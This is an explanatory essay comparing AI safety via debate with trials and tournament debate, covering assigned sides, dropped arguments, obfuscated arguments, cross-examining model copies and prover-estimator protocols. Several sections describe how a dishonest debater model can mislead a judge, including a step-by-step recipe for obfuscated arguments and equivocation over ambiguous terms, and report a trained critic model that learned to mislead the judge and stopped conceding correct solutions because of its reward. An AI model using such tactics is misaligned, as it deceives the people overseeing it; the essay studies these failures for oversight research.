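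Financial pressure can also outweigh a firm's concern for its reputation. Gilson and Mnookin cite the accountants who failed to uncover a massive fraud at the insurer Equity Funding, a client that provided over 40% of their revenue. By comparison, the accounting firm Peat, Marwick, Mitchell earned only 0.5% of its revenue from its largest client. A developer that earns most of its income from one model would have a similar reason to overlook that model's faults.

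A developer could also measure how often a model makes false statements over thousands of debates on questions with known answers. This would be more precise than gossip among lawyers, who often have to guess from a few cases whether another lawyer was obstructive or had a difficult client. A lawyer's reputation helps clients decide whom to trust, but it is also valuable to the lawyer, who loses it by cheating. A model loses nothing when a new lie raises its measured rate of false statements, unless the developer makes its training or release depend on that rate. The rate could still help a judge decide how much to believe claims that neither side can support with a quote, if the model is as honest on questions that nobody can check as it was on the test questions.

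## Assigned sides and unanswered arguments in competitive debate

Tournament debaters usually cannot turn down a side, whereas a lawyer with a reputation for candour can turn down a client who wants to hide evidence. Organisers assign sides to compare the teams' skill, since a weak team could do well by always defending the easier position. Irving and colleagues want true answers from their debaters, so they let each one choose what to defend. They also changed what happens to arguments that nobody answers. In theory, both changes make AI debate better suited than a tournament to finding the truth, but most experiments have gone back to assigned sides.

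### Who chooses the side

In American policy debate, an affirmative team proposes a plan that falls under a set resolution, and a negative team argues against it. Each team argues four to eight rounds at a tournament and switches sides between them, according to the National Speech & Debate Association's student guide, *Debate 101*. Parliamentary formats give speakers much less notice of the topic. In the middle-school programme covered by Shuster and Meany's manual for adjudicators, *Judging Debates* (2004), every debate has a different motion, and teams have twenty minutes to prepare after hearing it.

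Switching sides makes the ranking fairer, because a lopsided motion helps and hurts every team about equally over a tournament, but it doesn't help the adjudicator of a single round decide whether the motion is true. Irving and colleagues suggest a version of this rule for AI debate, in which each debate is held twice so that both debaters speak first once, and the judge decides who did better overall. This removes any advantage from the speaking order but gives the judge twice as much to read.

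One proposal for AI debate drops assigned sides. Both debaters may defend the same answer, and neither earns a reward for defending a falsehood. The stated reasons are that nobody can say in advance what fooling the judge would mean, and that developers would not be explicitly training a system to deceive. Assigning sides is also hard in real use, because a developer would have to know which answer is wrong to make a debater defend it, and AI debate is for questions whose answers nobody knows.

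A debater who can choose any answer can also answer that the question is too hard to settle. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward this answer if the debater successfully argues that the doubt is justified. In the holiday example, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska cancels out. Here AI debate looks stronger than a tournament, where the adjudicator has to pick a winner even if neither team has shown anything. But if claiming that a question is too hard always won, the debates would be useless. Developers would notice if debaters did this constantly, but they might miss a debater who won this way on a question that had an answer.

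### Why experimenters assign sides anyway

Irving and colleagues expect both debaters to be honest under optimal play, but in their experiments they assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie. People often tell the truth even when lying would benefit them, so two human debaters free to choose might both be honest, and the researchers would learn nothing about whether lying works. If the honest side beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play as well as possible should become honest.

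Michael and colleagues assigned sides for a similar reason, so that one debater always defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues' account of experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, describes physics debates between an honest and a dishonest debater. Kenton and colleagues point out that Radhakrishnan (2023) and Arnesen and colleagues (2024), who trained language models to debate, made the models argue for the wrong answer half the time.

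These experiments test the central claim well because they pit a lie directly against the truth. But the same accuracy with assigned sides can correspond to very different results once debaters choose their own. Suppose the honest side wins 84% of debates, the rate at which Michael and colleagues' judges found the right answer. If it wins 84% of the time on every question, a debater always does better by telling the truth, so both debaters would give the right answer and the judge would almost certainly choose it.

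Now suppose the honest side wins 95% of the time on 80 questions and 40% of the time on 20 harder ones. The average is still 84%. But on the harder questions, a debater does better by defending the false answer, whatever the opponent does. Two well-trained debaters would both defend it, and the judge would never hear the case for the truth. Accuracy on those 20 questions would fall from 40% to zero. On the other 80, both would defend the true answer, so accuracy over all 100 would be 80%.

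Researchers can tell these cases apart by debating the same question several times. Michael and colleagues did this with some of their questions and found no clear evidence that the question strongly determined the outcome. This is mildly reassuring, but they averaged only about 1.5 debates per question, too few to find a small group of questions where lying helps a debater win.

Assigned sides also give the judge information that would be missing in real use. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so judges could accept any claim both debaters agreed on. They argue that this is harmless in the long run, because if honesty beats every dishonest strategy under this assumption, the best play is honest and it doesn't matter what judges do when both debaters lie. But both debaters may well be dishonest early in training, and Barnes and colleagues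 worry that a judge who rewards only complete honesty would give them no reason to become slightly more honest, and so no path to the best play.

Even when Kenton, Siegel and colleagues let one debater choose its answer in their 2024 study, the opponent still had to argue against it.

### Two instructions for the same critic

In their 2026 experiment on mathematics, Kenton and colleagues did not assign an answer to either Alice, who solved the problems, or Bob, who commented on her solutions. They tried two sets of instructions for Bob.

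Under the "Honest Broker" instructions, his main duty was to the truth. If Alice was wrong, he had to find the one error that changed her answer and explain it clearly. If she was right, he had to confirm that he had found no important flaw. Under the "Incentive-Aligned" instructions, he had to give the strongest possible evidence against her solution. If he couldn't find a mistake, he had to point the judge to the part that most needed checking, without suggesting that the solution was correct, since he might have missed something.

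Bob learned the same habit of looking for faults under both sets of instructions, including quibbling about the wording of the problem. He earned only the votes that Alice lost, so an honest broker who confirmed a correct solution could expect almost none. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end.

The payment assigned Bob a side even though nobody had told him to take one. Like the negative team in policy debate, he could win only if his opponent lost. When Alice was right, he had to mislead the judge or lose, which is what Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid. In their version, he could have given the same answer as Alice and competed to support it better. Paying Bob whenever the judge reaches the correct verdict would instead require an answer key, which developers won't have for the questions that matter most.

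A court can punish a lawyer who puts winning ahead of the duty of candour, but Bob faced no penalty for breaking his instructions. AI debate looks weaker than a trial here, though developers can change a reward more easily than a legislature can change how lawyers are paid.

### When nobody answers an argument

Judges in policy debate often treat an unanswered, or "dropped", argument as conceded, even if they disagree with it. Teams therefore benefit from presenting more arguments than their opponents have time to answer, and many policy debaters speak extremely fast for that reason. Irving and colleagues contrast this rule with their own, under which a debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments and may ignore the rest.

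Tournament practice varies in how it treats dropped, or unanswered, arguments. NCFCA's *Team Policy Debate Judge Reminders and FAQs*, guidance from a league for home-schooled students, advises judges that a team can drop a lesser argument and still win the round if a more important one outweighs it. In *Judge Philosophies*, a collection of statements by tournament judges, one judge warns that a barely developed argument may not persuade them "even if it is dropped".

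Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a town should replace its diesel buses with electric ones. Alice says it should and gives five reasons, one of which is false because the grant she mentions closed last year. Bob has three minutes to reply, and a proper answer to any argument takes one.

| Alice's argument | True? | Bob's reply if dropped points count as conceded | Bob's reply if one flaw is enough |
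|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity costs less than diesel | Yes | Says electricity prices are rising | None |
| The buses are quieter | Yes | None | None |
| A national grant pays 40% of the price | No | Shows that the grant has closed | Spends all three minutes showing that the grant has closed |
| The buses need fewer repairs | Yes | Says batteries are expensive to replace | None |
| The air near schools will be cleaner | Yes | None | None |
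| Likely winner | | Alice, who says that Bob conceded quieter streets and cleaner air | Bob |

Under the tournament rule, the false argument hurt Alice very little and used up a third of Bob's time. A sixth argument would have helped her even more, whether or not it was true. If one flaw is enough to lose, each extra argument makes her more likely to lose. Suppose each argument independently has a 10% chance of containing a mistake that Bob can expose. Alice then has a 10% chance of being caught with one argument and a 41% chance with five, so she does best to present only what she needs and can defend.

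AI debate therefore looks stronger than policy debate at discouraging false arguments. But Bob's victory does not show that the town should keep its diesel buses. If the town can afford electric buses without the grant, Alice gave the right answer and still lost. Irving and colleagues accept results like this because the rule keeps debates short. They expect trained debaters to avoid the problem by not mentioning the grant.

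But judges may not follow the rule that one flaw decides the debate. Irving and colleagues describe a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. The opponent shows that the weaker point is misleading, but the judge may still believe the convincing one, so Irving and colleagues think explicit instructions will be important. Michael and colleagues did not use the rule, so their results don't show how well people judge under it.

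### Many weak pieces of evidence

Irving and colleagues also worry about conclusions that rest on several weak pieces of evidence. Suppose five independent clues each double the odds that a painting is genuine. Together they raise even odds to 32 to 1, or about 97%. If Bob shows that one clue is worthless, the odds fall to 16 to 1, still about 94%. A judge who ruled against Alice because of that one clue would reject an answer that was very probably right.

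One remedy is to make debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent gains by attacking a weak point only if the debater overstated it. If Alice correctly says that a clue adds a little support, Bob gains nothing by calling it weak. Irving and colleagues say that this needs testing, because people often find arguments about probability hard to judge.

They also suggest having one debater summarise all the evidence and letting the other challenge any part of it. This works perfectly, they say, when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition. Independent clues about the painting come close to this, since each one doubles the odds no matter what the others show. But if two experts relied on the same old letter, their opinions should not count twice. Neither opinion contains a mistake, so Bob has to attack the claim that they are independent. A judge who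 doesn't understand why independence matters may not see that Bob has found a flaw in the summary.

The tournament rule handles such cases better in one respect, because an adjudicator who compares all the unrefuted arguments will not discard four good clues over one bad one. Its weakness is that the four may be unrefuted only because Bob ran out of time to answer them.

### Attack and defence

Policy debate does have one rule under which a single flaw ends the round. The negative team can argue that the affirmative team's plan does not fall under the resolution. Under the rules of one small league, set out in Christian Communicators of America's *Policy Debate FAQ* (2018), the negative team must raise this in its first speech. If the judge agrees, the round ends and the negative team wins. If the judge disagrees, the debate continues without further argument on the point, so only the negative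 team can win the round on this question.

The affirmative team has a different advantage because it knows its own plan. NCFCA warns judges that the negative team may be hearing the plan for the first time and may have to rely on probing questions, logic and common sense.

Hubinger was concerned that AI debate would have similar asymmetries, between attack and defence and between building a case and tearing one down. Barnes and colleagues report this concern alongside a problem they had seen themselves. A dishonest debater would divide a physics problem in a misleading way, then make claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such a case than when they made their own. The researchers therefore designed a format in which both sides do the same things.

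1. Both debaters write a short argument for their position at the same time. It consists of two to four claims.
2. Both write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time.
3. Each debater concedes or disputes each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's argument.
4. The next round is about one of the disputed objections, and the process repeats.
5. When no disputed objections remain, or the debate reaches a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the debate.

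Two disputed objections could lead to very different debates, so the researchers made the test harder by letting the dishonest debater choose between them. The format lets the honest side present a better way of thinking about the problem. Bob, the critic in Kenton and colleagues' setup, couldn't do this because he could only attack. In early trials that didn't limit the length of his criticisms, he won on almost every problem by writing at length, much as fast speakers win in policy debate. AI debate can therefore have the same imbalance as a tournament unless its designers remove it.

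Barnes and colleagues' debate format also keeps a milder version of the rule on dropped arguments. If a debate ends with every objection conceded, the judge should assume that each was probably valid and that there was no obvious objection to anything else. Barnes and colleagues doubt that this is quite right. Suppose an honest debater would win 70% of the time by disputing a false objection, but 80% by conceding it and relying on the rest of her argument. She will concede, and the judge will treat the objection as probably valid, although it would have failed 70% of the time. A lawyer makes the same calculation in deciding not to contest a minor fact, but the jury can still weigh that fact with everything else.

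### Debaters from the university team

Before language models could argue well, Project Debater was the best-known AI system in the tournament format. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim et al., 2021) describes it, and Michael and colleagues mention it as a complex system that competes with people in formal debates. It showed that a machine can speak on a motion and respond to a human opponent. But it is little evidence about AI debate as a safety method, because winning a round does not require the motion to be true, and the system was not built to help a judge find a correct answer.

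The 2023 experiment at New York University used tournament debaters in a contest that had correct answers. At least 15 of the 19 participants, including three of the researchers, had a year or more of competitive debate experience. Participants both debated and judged.

Debate training probably made the liars better, because competitive debaters are used to defending positions they did not choose. That makes the test harder and the result more convincing. But the training may also have made the judges better, which makes the result less convincing. Someone who has often argued weak cases knows how others disguise them, and an adjudicator learns to track which points each side has answered. The two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and the better half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time. People without this background might do worse, though the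 study had no comparison group to show how much the training mattered.

Some tournament habits did not carry over well. Judges rated how well debaters engaged with their opponents' arguments on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave the human debaters an average of only 2.5, compared with 1.6 for GPT-4. Presentation, which matters in many tournaments, also sometimes influenced the judges. Rhetoric and style swayed them in 8% of the debates they got wrong, and superficial features of the honest debater's behaviour did so in 13%.

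The researchers encouraged competition with leaderboards for judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters, and held regular meetings to discuss debates that had gone wrong. They also told judges the correct answer after every debate. Debating teams improve in much the same way, but their adjudicators never find out whether the motion was true. A judge supervising a superhuman system usually wouldn't learn the correct answer either.

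## Evasive answers and arguments too long to refute

The format in which both debaters build a case and object to the other's grew out of debates that had gone wrong. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. One question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because the cube was already displacing its own weight of water.

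At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and Mechanical Turk workers judged the transcripts, but they rushed. The researchers then found clever, motivated judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still did not work reliably.

### Pinning down a debater who dodges

An honest debater is supposed to win by attacking the flaw in the false argument, but the dishonest debaters kept moving away from it. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied through the iceberg. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections each side had answered. The free-text debates handled evasion less well than a trial, where refusing to answer can be contempt of court.

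The researchers responded by limiting each new round to one disputed claim. But a liar who sometimes chose the next topic could then return to the same question forever. A later version of the rules deducts a small part of a debater's score for choosing the topic, and the debate ends if neither side accepts the deduction.

The narrowing works as it does in Irving and colleagues' prime-counting game. Barnes and colleagues use a version small enough to check by hand, in which the dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20 when there are eight.

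1. The dishonest debater splits the total into five primes up to 10 and four between 10 and 20.
2. The honest debater objects to the five, because there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7).
3. The dishonest debater splits the five into three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10.
4. The honest debater objects to the two, because the only prime above 5 and up to 10 is 7.

One more split would leave a single number, such as 9, and the judge can see that 9 is three times three. But the dishonest debater can still defend step 4. If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the range does contain two primes, 5 and 7. The flaw is then in step 3, which counts 5 twice. A debater who never says which meaning they intend can defend whichever step the opponent attacks.

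The word "between" is easy to clear up, but many phrases in the physics debates were not. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water spills over the side of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, whose displacement does increase, or the ice with its air, whose displacement does not. Water would spill only if the total displacement increased. If the honest debater denied that the increase would cause a spill, the dishonest debater claimed to mean the ice with its air. If the honest debater denied the increase, the dishonest debater claimed to mean the ice alone. Arguments were limited to 250 characters, too few to explain this to a judge reliably. The judge could not simply rule against ambiguous statements, because honest debaters make them too.

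### Questioning a copy of the opponent

For this problem the researchers borrowed cross-examination from the courtroom and changed it in a way that only software allows.

1. A debater picks an earlier statement by the opponent and writes a question about it.
2. The system restores a copy of the opponent as it was just after making that statement.
3. The copy answers without knowing anything that has happened in the debate since.
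4. The debater can put the question to fresh copies, around ten times in all, and none of them knows what the others answered.
5. The debater may show the judge one of the answers in place of an argument.

Suppose the honest debater asks the copies whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If they say it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If they say it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If their answers differ, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. A liar that answers each way half the time has a 99.8% chance of contradicting itself at least once in ten answers.

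A witness in court knows what the lawyer has already asked and can shape each answer to fit. Courts come closest to questioning separate copies of an AI debater when they keep witnesses out of the room during each other's testimony. But two witnesses can honestly remember an event differently, whereas two copies start with identical memories, so AI debate looks much stronger than a trial at exposing inconsistent answers. A court, however, can compel an answer, and it can hold a person to a story they remember telling, under threat of a perjury charge. If a copy avoids the question, the opponent can only show the judge the evasion and hope the judge holds it against the liar.

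Asking ten times also hurts honest debaters. If an honest copy words its answer badly 5% of the time, ten questions give the opponent a 40% chance of at least one bad answer to show the judge. Showing the judge all ten answers might be fairer. Barnes and colleagues worried that the method rewards a debater for being unpredictable to the opponent while agreeing with its own copies. When both sides are copies of one model, this is like rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where a team loses unless its members all make the same move. Barnes and colleagues suspected that such a game has no stable solution, which could make training erratic.

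Human debaters cannot be restored to an earlier moment in a debate, so the researchers designed substitutes for doing so. In one, each team has two members, one of whom leaves the room. If a debater suspects that an opponent has changed the meaning of a statement, the opponent's absent teammate reads the debate up to that statement and answers the same question. The challenger's teammate then sees both answers and wins the debate by correctly guessing which came from the person who had been outside. The researchers had not tested this, and a reader pointed out that a blind guess is right half of the time, so any team that expects to lose should challenge.

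In theory, if debaters have unlimited computing power, questioning copies of them raises the limit of what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose only checkable proofs are exponentially long.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

The next failure happened without any dodging, when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about whether two pipes would squirt water equally far. She believed that without friction they had to, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

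In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a liar can often produce such arguments on purpose, and that they could do so themselves for every physics question they had been studying. Their recipe for an obfuscated argument is roughly as follows.

1. Start with the answer to defend.
2. Find a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true even if the answer is wrong.
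3. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. Defend the claim in the same way, and repeat.

If each new claim has an even chance of being true, the chance that ten in a row are false is about one in a thousand. So the liar soon reaches a claim that is true and easy to defend. The flaw is in an earlier step, which the liar did not have to identify either.

Suppose an argument has 200 steps and exactly one is wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the honest one doesn't know which step is wrong. Challenging one step at random would find the flaw 0.5% of the time, so the dishonest debater would win 99.5% of the debates and be rewarded for it in training. With 20 challenges, the honest debater would find the flaw 10% of the time. Reaching 90% would take 180 challenges, which would have the judge check nearly the whole argument. If 40 of the 200 steps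 were wrong, however, ten random challenges would find at least one about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an unrefuted argument only if it is short enough to search or would have to contain many flaws to be wrong.

Even the prime-counting game fails in this way, because Irving and colleagues' proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Suppose the debaters can count primes exactly only in blocks of a million numbers and must estimate larger ranges, but know the true total up to a trillion from a published table. The liar adds 1,000 to the total and spreads the excess evenly, so that the count for every large range looks plausible. The honest debater must pick a half at random about twenty times to reach a block it can count. Roughly 1,000 of the million blocks contain an error, so the honest debater catches the lie about 0.1% of the time.

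The judge has trouble with obfuscated arguments because honest arguments can look the same. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unpublished primes. The honest debater says that the number has smaller prime factors because a reliable test shows it is not prime, and gives a proof that the test works. The liar picks a number X and says that there is no factor below X and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which without finding the factors. The liar can make the same objection to the honest debater's proof, claiming that one of its steps is wrong but nobody can tell which.

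Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool anyone for long, because a judge could learn that errors in such proofs are much easier to find than factors. But mathematicians have believed some false proofs for years, and the physics arguments gave no such clue. When the researchers wrote out honest arguments in the same style, each was less than half done after about 30 steps. On the steps they reached, the two sides' confidence never differed by more than about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step, which they think is probably asking too much.

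Small differences like these also require a different way of scoring. Suppose a step has a 98% chance of being true, the honest debater says 98%, and the liar says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the liar wins 98% of the time. The researchers therefore scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave it. The liar then scores 0.03 points more than the honest debater when the step is true and 7.6 points less when it is false, so exaggerating lowers the liar's score by about 0.12 points on average.

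### Putting the burden of proof on one side

Under the rules of the 2019 debates, an argument counted as sound if the opponent could not show a flaw. In court, the plaintiff in a civil case usually has to prove the claim, and the prosecution in a criminal case has to meet a higher standard of proof. If the evidence leaves the jury unable to decide, the side with the burden of proof loses. AI debate could copy this with the rule Michael and colleagues suggest for the worst case, which requires a debater to prove its own claim to win.

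To test the rule, imagine 100 true answers and 100 false ones. Half of the true answers have a five-step argument that the judge can check completely. The other half have only a 200-step argument, of which the judge can check one step. A liar can defend any false answer with either kind of argument, but after enough training will always choose the 200-step kind and hide one flaw in it.

| | An unrefuted argument wins | Every step needs proof |
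|---|---|---|
| 50 true answers with a short argument | Accepts 50 | Accepts 50 |
| 50 true answers with only a long argument | Accepts 50 | Rejects 50 |
| 100 false answers with a long argument | Accepts 99 or 100 | Rejects 100 |
| Correct verdicts out of 200 | 100 or 101 | 150 |

The burden of proof helps here. Everything the judge accepts is true, whereas under the other rule half of it is false. The liar also gains nothing from complexity, and an honest debater who has both a short argument and a long one will use the short one. But the rule discards all 50 true answers that need a long argument, which are the answers people most need an AI system for, and a model trained on these verdicts would learn to avoid such answers. Because the judge can't tell these answers from false ones, the choice of rule only determines whether the judge rejects true answers or accepts false ones.

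Whether it is worthwhile to reject a claim because its argument is too long to refute depends on what happens after the rejection. Wrongly rejecting a safe program only delays its release. But if two debaters propose different treatments for a patient, both may rely on long arguments, and rejecting both would leave the patient untreated, which may be the worst choice. A court avoids this difficulty because the law assigns the burden of proof in advance and the court can leave things as they were.

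### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by giving up the gradual narrowing. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains the protocol using the example of a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. A researcher writes instructions for the review, which include collecting the studies, dropping any with clear flaws, keeping only randomised trials, and combining the results. Many of these steps need human judgement.

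1. The first debater carries out the instructions and writes down every step, including a prediction of what a human expert would say about each study.
2. The second debater points to one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, and the verdict depends on it.

An honest opponent can find the flaw by repeating each written step and comparing the results. If the review has 2,000 steps, a person checks only one. The honest debater needs little more computation than the review itself, however much the other debater uses.

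The protocol requires an argument in which a person can judge every step. An AI system may answer quickly using patterns learned from an enormous amount of data, but a version of its reasoning that a person could check might be as long as that data. Suppose the system needs 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full explanation would have a million steps. If the debaters expanded only the disputed step, they would write 2,000, but the opponent would again have to know which step to dispute, so the problem of obfuscated arguments would return.

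One proposal lets the opponent test whether anyone can answer the kind of question the argument depends on. With RSA-2048, for example, the honest debater could multiply two large primes and ask the liar whether the product has a factor below some number. The honest debater knows the answer because it chose the primes. If the liar can't answer, the judge has reason to doubt its claims about RSA-2048. A lawyer does something similar by asking an expert witness about a case whose outcome is already known. The method works only for some types of problem.

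Pointing to a single step also takes very little of the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate a judge has to read. Suppose Alice writes down the one-bit result of each step in a million-step calculation, and Bob identifies the false step with a 20-bit number. The judge reads that number, the result of that step and the two results it depends on, which is 23 bits in total. The paper proves that, for every problem that a debate of reasonable length can settle, the number of bits needed grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Jurors, by contrast, have to sit through all the evidence.

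But the proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows where the false step is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge can still read so little when the debaters' computing power is limited. In the example with one flaw in 200 steps, a judge could check Bob's challenge quickly, but if Bob had to guess, he would challenge a sound step 99.5% of the time.

### Putting a probability on every step

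*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which Bob can win without finding the flaw in Alice's argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a claim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in the next round. She earns points between rounds if Bob's probabilities for the parts are inconsistent with the one he gave for the whole, and in the last round if his probability differs from the judge's decision. In both cases she must have named the direction of his error, and larger errors earn her more points.

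In a simplified version with all 200 steps in one round, Bob says that the argument fails because exactly one step is wrong, and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. He therefore gives each step a 99.5% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she will probably pick a true step. Bob's estimate for that step is off by only half a percentage point, so she earns almost nothing.

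But a dishonest Bob could give the same figures when all 200 steps are true. Alice would know he was wrong about the conclusion, but he would again be off by only half a point on any step she picked. The protocol cannot distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both arguments, which in effect places the burden of proof on Alice.

She can meet that burden without writing out every step if her argument is stable, a condition similar to the one in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In a stable argument with parameter ρ, if each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. In a chain of 200 steps that all have to hold, ρ is 200, so a 0.5% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

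Suppose that 200 of 300 studies favour a drug, and Alice claims that a majority do. Her claim fails only if at least 50 of the 200, a quarter of them, are wrong, so ρ is 4. To deny the conclusion outright, Bob has to give figures for the favourable studies that are wrong by 25 percentage points on average, and Alice can point to one of them. If he is wrong by only half a point on each, he can lower the probability of her conclusion by at most two points.

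Brown-Cohen and colleagues say a small ρ is realistic in legal arguments and empirical science, because the conclusions rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. That fits a case with several independent witnesses, but not most mathematical proofs or a prosecution whose theory fails if one link is false. For mathematics, the researchers suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check and using prover-estimator debate for the less precise claims.

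Stability also affects how much the model learns from each debate. Suppose the debaters split each claim into ten smaller ones for three rounds. With the original rules and blind challenges, the honest side catches a single flaw about once in 1,000 debates. With prover-estimator debate and a ρ of 4, it takes on the order of 64 debates for the scores to carry useful information.

The guarantees depend on further assumptions. Alice must be able to answer every smaller question in her own argument, so the protocol doesn't help with true answers that she knows only by intuition. If she can't, or if her argument is unstable, an honest Bob still wins on average when she is wrong, but true answers lose too. Bob may need more computing power than Alice, and the amount the proof allows him rises about eightfold with each extra claim in a round. An argument of 200 steps would therefore have to be split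 across several rounds. The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so a judge may get a particular debate wrong.

The original version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the definition above is the corrected one. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by constructing one with access to the correct answers, which developers will not have. It does not show whether ordinary training would produce such an estimator.

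## Judges who think like the advocates, and debaters who exceed them

Even when two debaters narrow a long argument to a single claim, a person or a weaker model still has to judge that claim. In a trial, jurors and lawyers have much the same kind of mind. They use the same concepts, lose concentration after about the same number of hours, and have met flattery, bluster and selective quotation before. The gap between them is one of knowledge. The lawyer knows more about the case, and an expert witness knows more about a subject such as surgery, but the juror could learn what they know, given enough time.

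A debater that thinks far better than people could differ from its judge in other ways. It might reason with concepts that nobody has formed yet, or keep a million pages in mind when the judge can manage ten. It might also persuade people in a way that nobody has learnt to distrust, because nobody has met it before. These differences make AI debate look weaker than a trial or a tournament. How much weaker depends on how well thinking like the advocates protects human judges, and on whether an equally able opponent can make up for what the judge lacks.

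### Arguments in words the judge does not know

Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob answers that the lemma follows easily from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge understands none of this, so the debaters narrow the dispute until they reach something like the following.

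1. The free functor from sets to groups is left adjoint to a forgetful functor.
2. There is only one forgetful functor.
3. A functor has only one left adjoint.
4. So there is only one free functor from sets to groups.

Alice accepts the first three statements and denies the fourth. The judge has never heard of a functor but can rule for Bob, because the reasoning has the same form as "the heir is the eldest child of the mayor, there is only one mayor, and a mayor has only one eldest child, so there is only one heir". Alice cannot switch to disputing another lemma, since she said that this was the first mistake.

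The judge accepted the first three statements only because Alice did. If one of them contains a flaw that Alice missed, the judge cannot notice it. Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether people are good at checking logical statements full of words they do not understand. Jurors seldom have to do this because witnesses can explain their terms. For example, a surgeon who mentions the femoral artery can point to where it runs in her own leg.

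A debate could also be too long for the judge to hold in mind. Irving and colleagues describe one with 100 statements, in which the judge can follow any three in a row but never the whole. This is enough in theory, just as a novice can referee a game of Go one move at a time, but they expect people to judge less well this way in practice. A jury, by contrast, hears closing speeches that put the whole case together, and it can go back over the evidence before it decides.

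The Go referee and the judge of the functors can both apply a rule mechanically, without understanding what it is about, but much human reasoning uses concepts that nobody knows how to turn into rules. Irving and colleagues give the example of a judge who does not understand probability and so cannot correctly combine several pieces of weak evidence, even if the debaters are honest. Somebody would first have to convince the judge that probability is a sound way to reason. Better arguments than ours may depend on methods as unfamiliar to us as probability is to that judge, and Irving and colleagues concede that it might be impossible to convince people that those methods are sound. An expert witness can usually explain a difficult idea to a jury because a teacher once explained it to the expert, but there may be no such explanation for an idea that an AI system worked out for itself.

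The consequences then depend on how the debate fails. If the debaters admit that they cannot settle the question in terms the judge can follow, the developer gets no answer. If one of them uses the judge's confusion to win with a false answer, the result could be disastrous, according to Irving and colleagues.

### A threshold for judges

Belief bias can make judges fail on simple questions too. Irving and colleagues ask what happens if Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. Suppose she says that the children at a party ran wild because of the cake. Bob cites experiments in which sugar made no difference and neither the children nor their parents knew who had eaten it. The judge distrusts such experiments. Both debaters know that the method is sound, but Alice has no reason to say so, and Bob may run out of turns before he can defend it.

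In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell propose a threshold above which debate helps judges and below which it misleads them. A simple calculation shows how such a threshold could arise. Suppose each exchange in a debate moves the judge either towards the truth or away from it, independently of the others, and the judge sides with whichever debater gained from more exchanges.

| Chance that an exchange moves the judge towards the truth | Correct verdicts after 1 exchange | After 7 | After 21 |
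|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 29% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 71% | 83% |

The same arithmetic applies to a majority vote among 7 or 21 independent judges, which is why Irving and Askell warn that voting can make weakly bad judgments worse.

They call the threshold an intuition and give two ways it could mislead. Debate could neither help nor hurt much for a wide middle range of judges. Or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. A person might judge the safety of bridges with 60% accuracy, but a subject on which they hold a firm prejudice with only 40%.

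Whether a judge is above the threshold also depends on the debaters. A dishonest debater skilled at choosing which points to raise could push a judge from 60% to 40%, and an equally skilled honest one could push the judge back. So a judge who does well when people argue might be below the threshold when AI systems argue.

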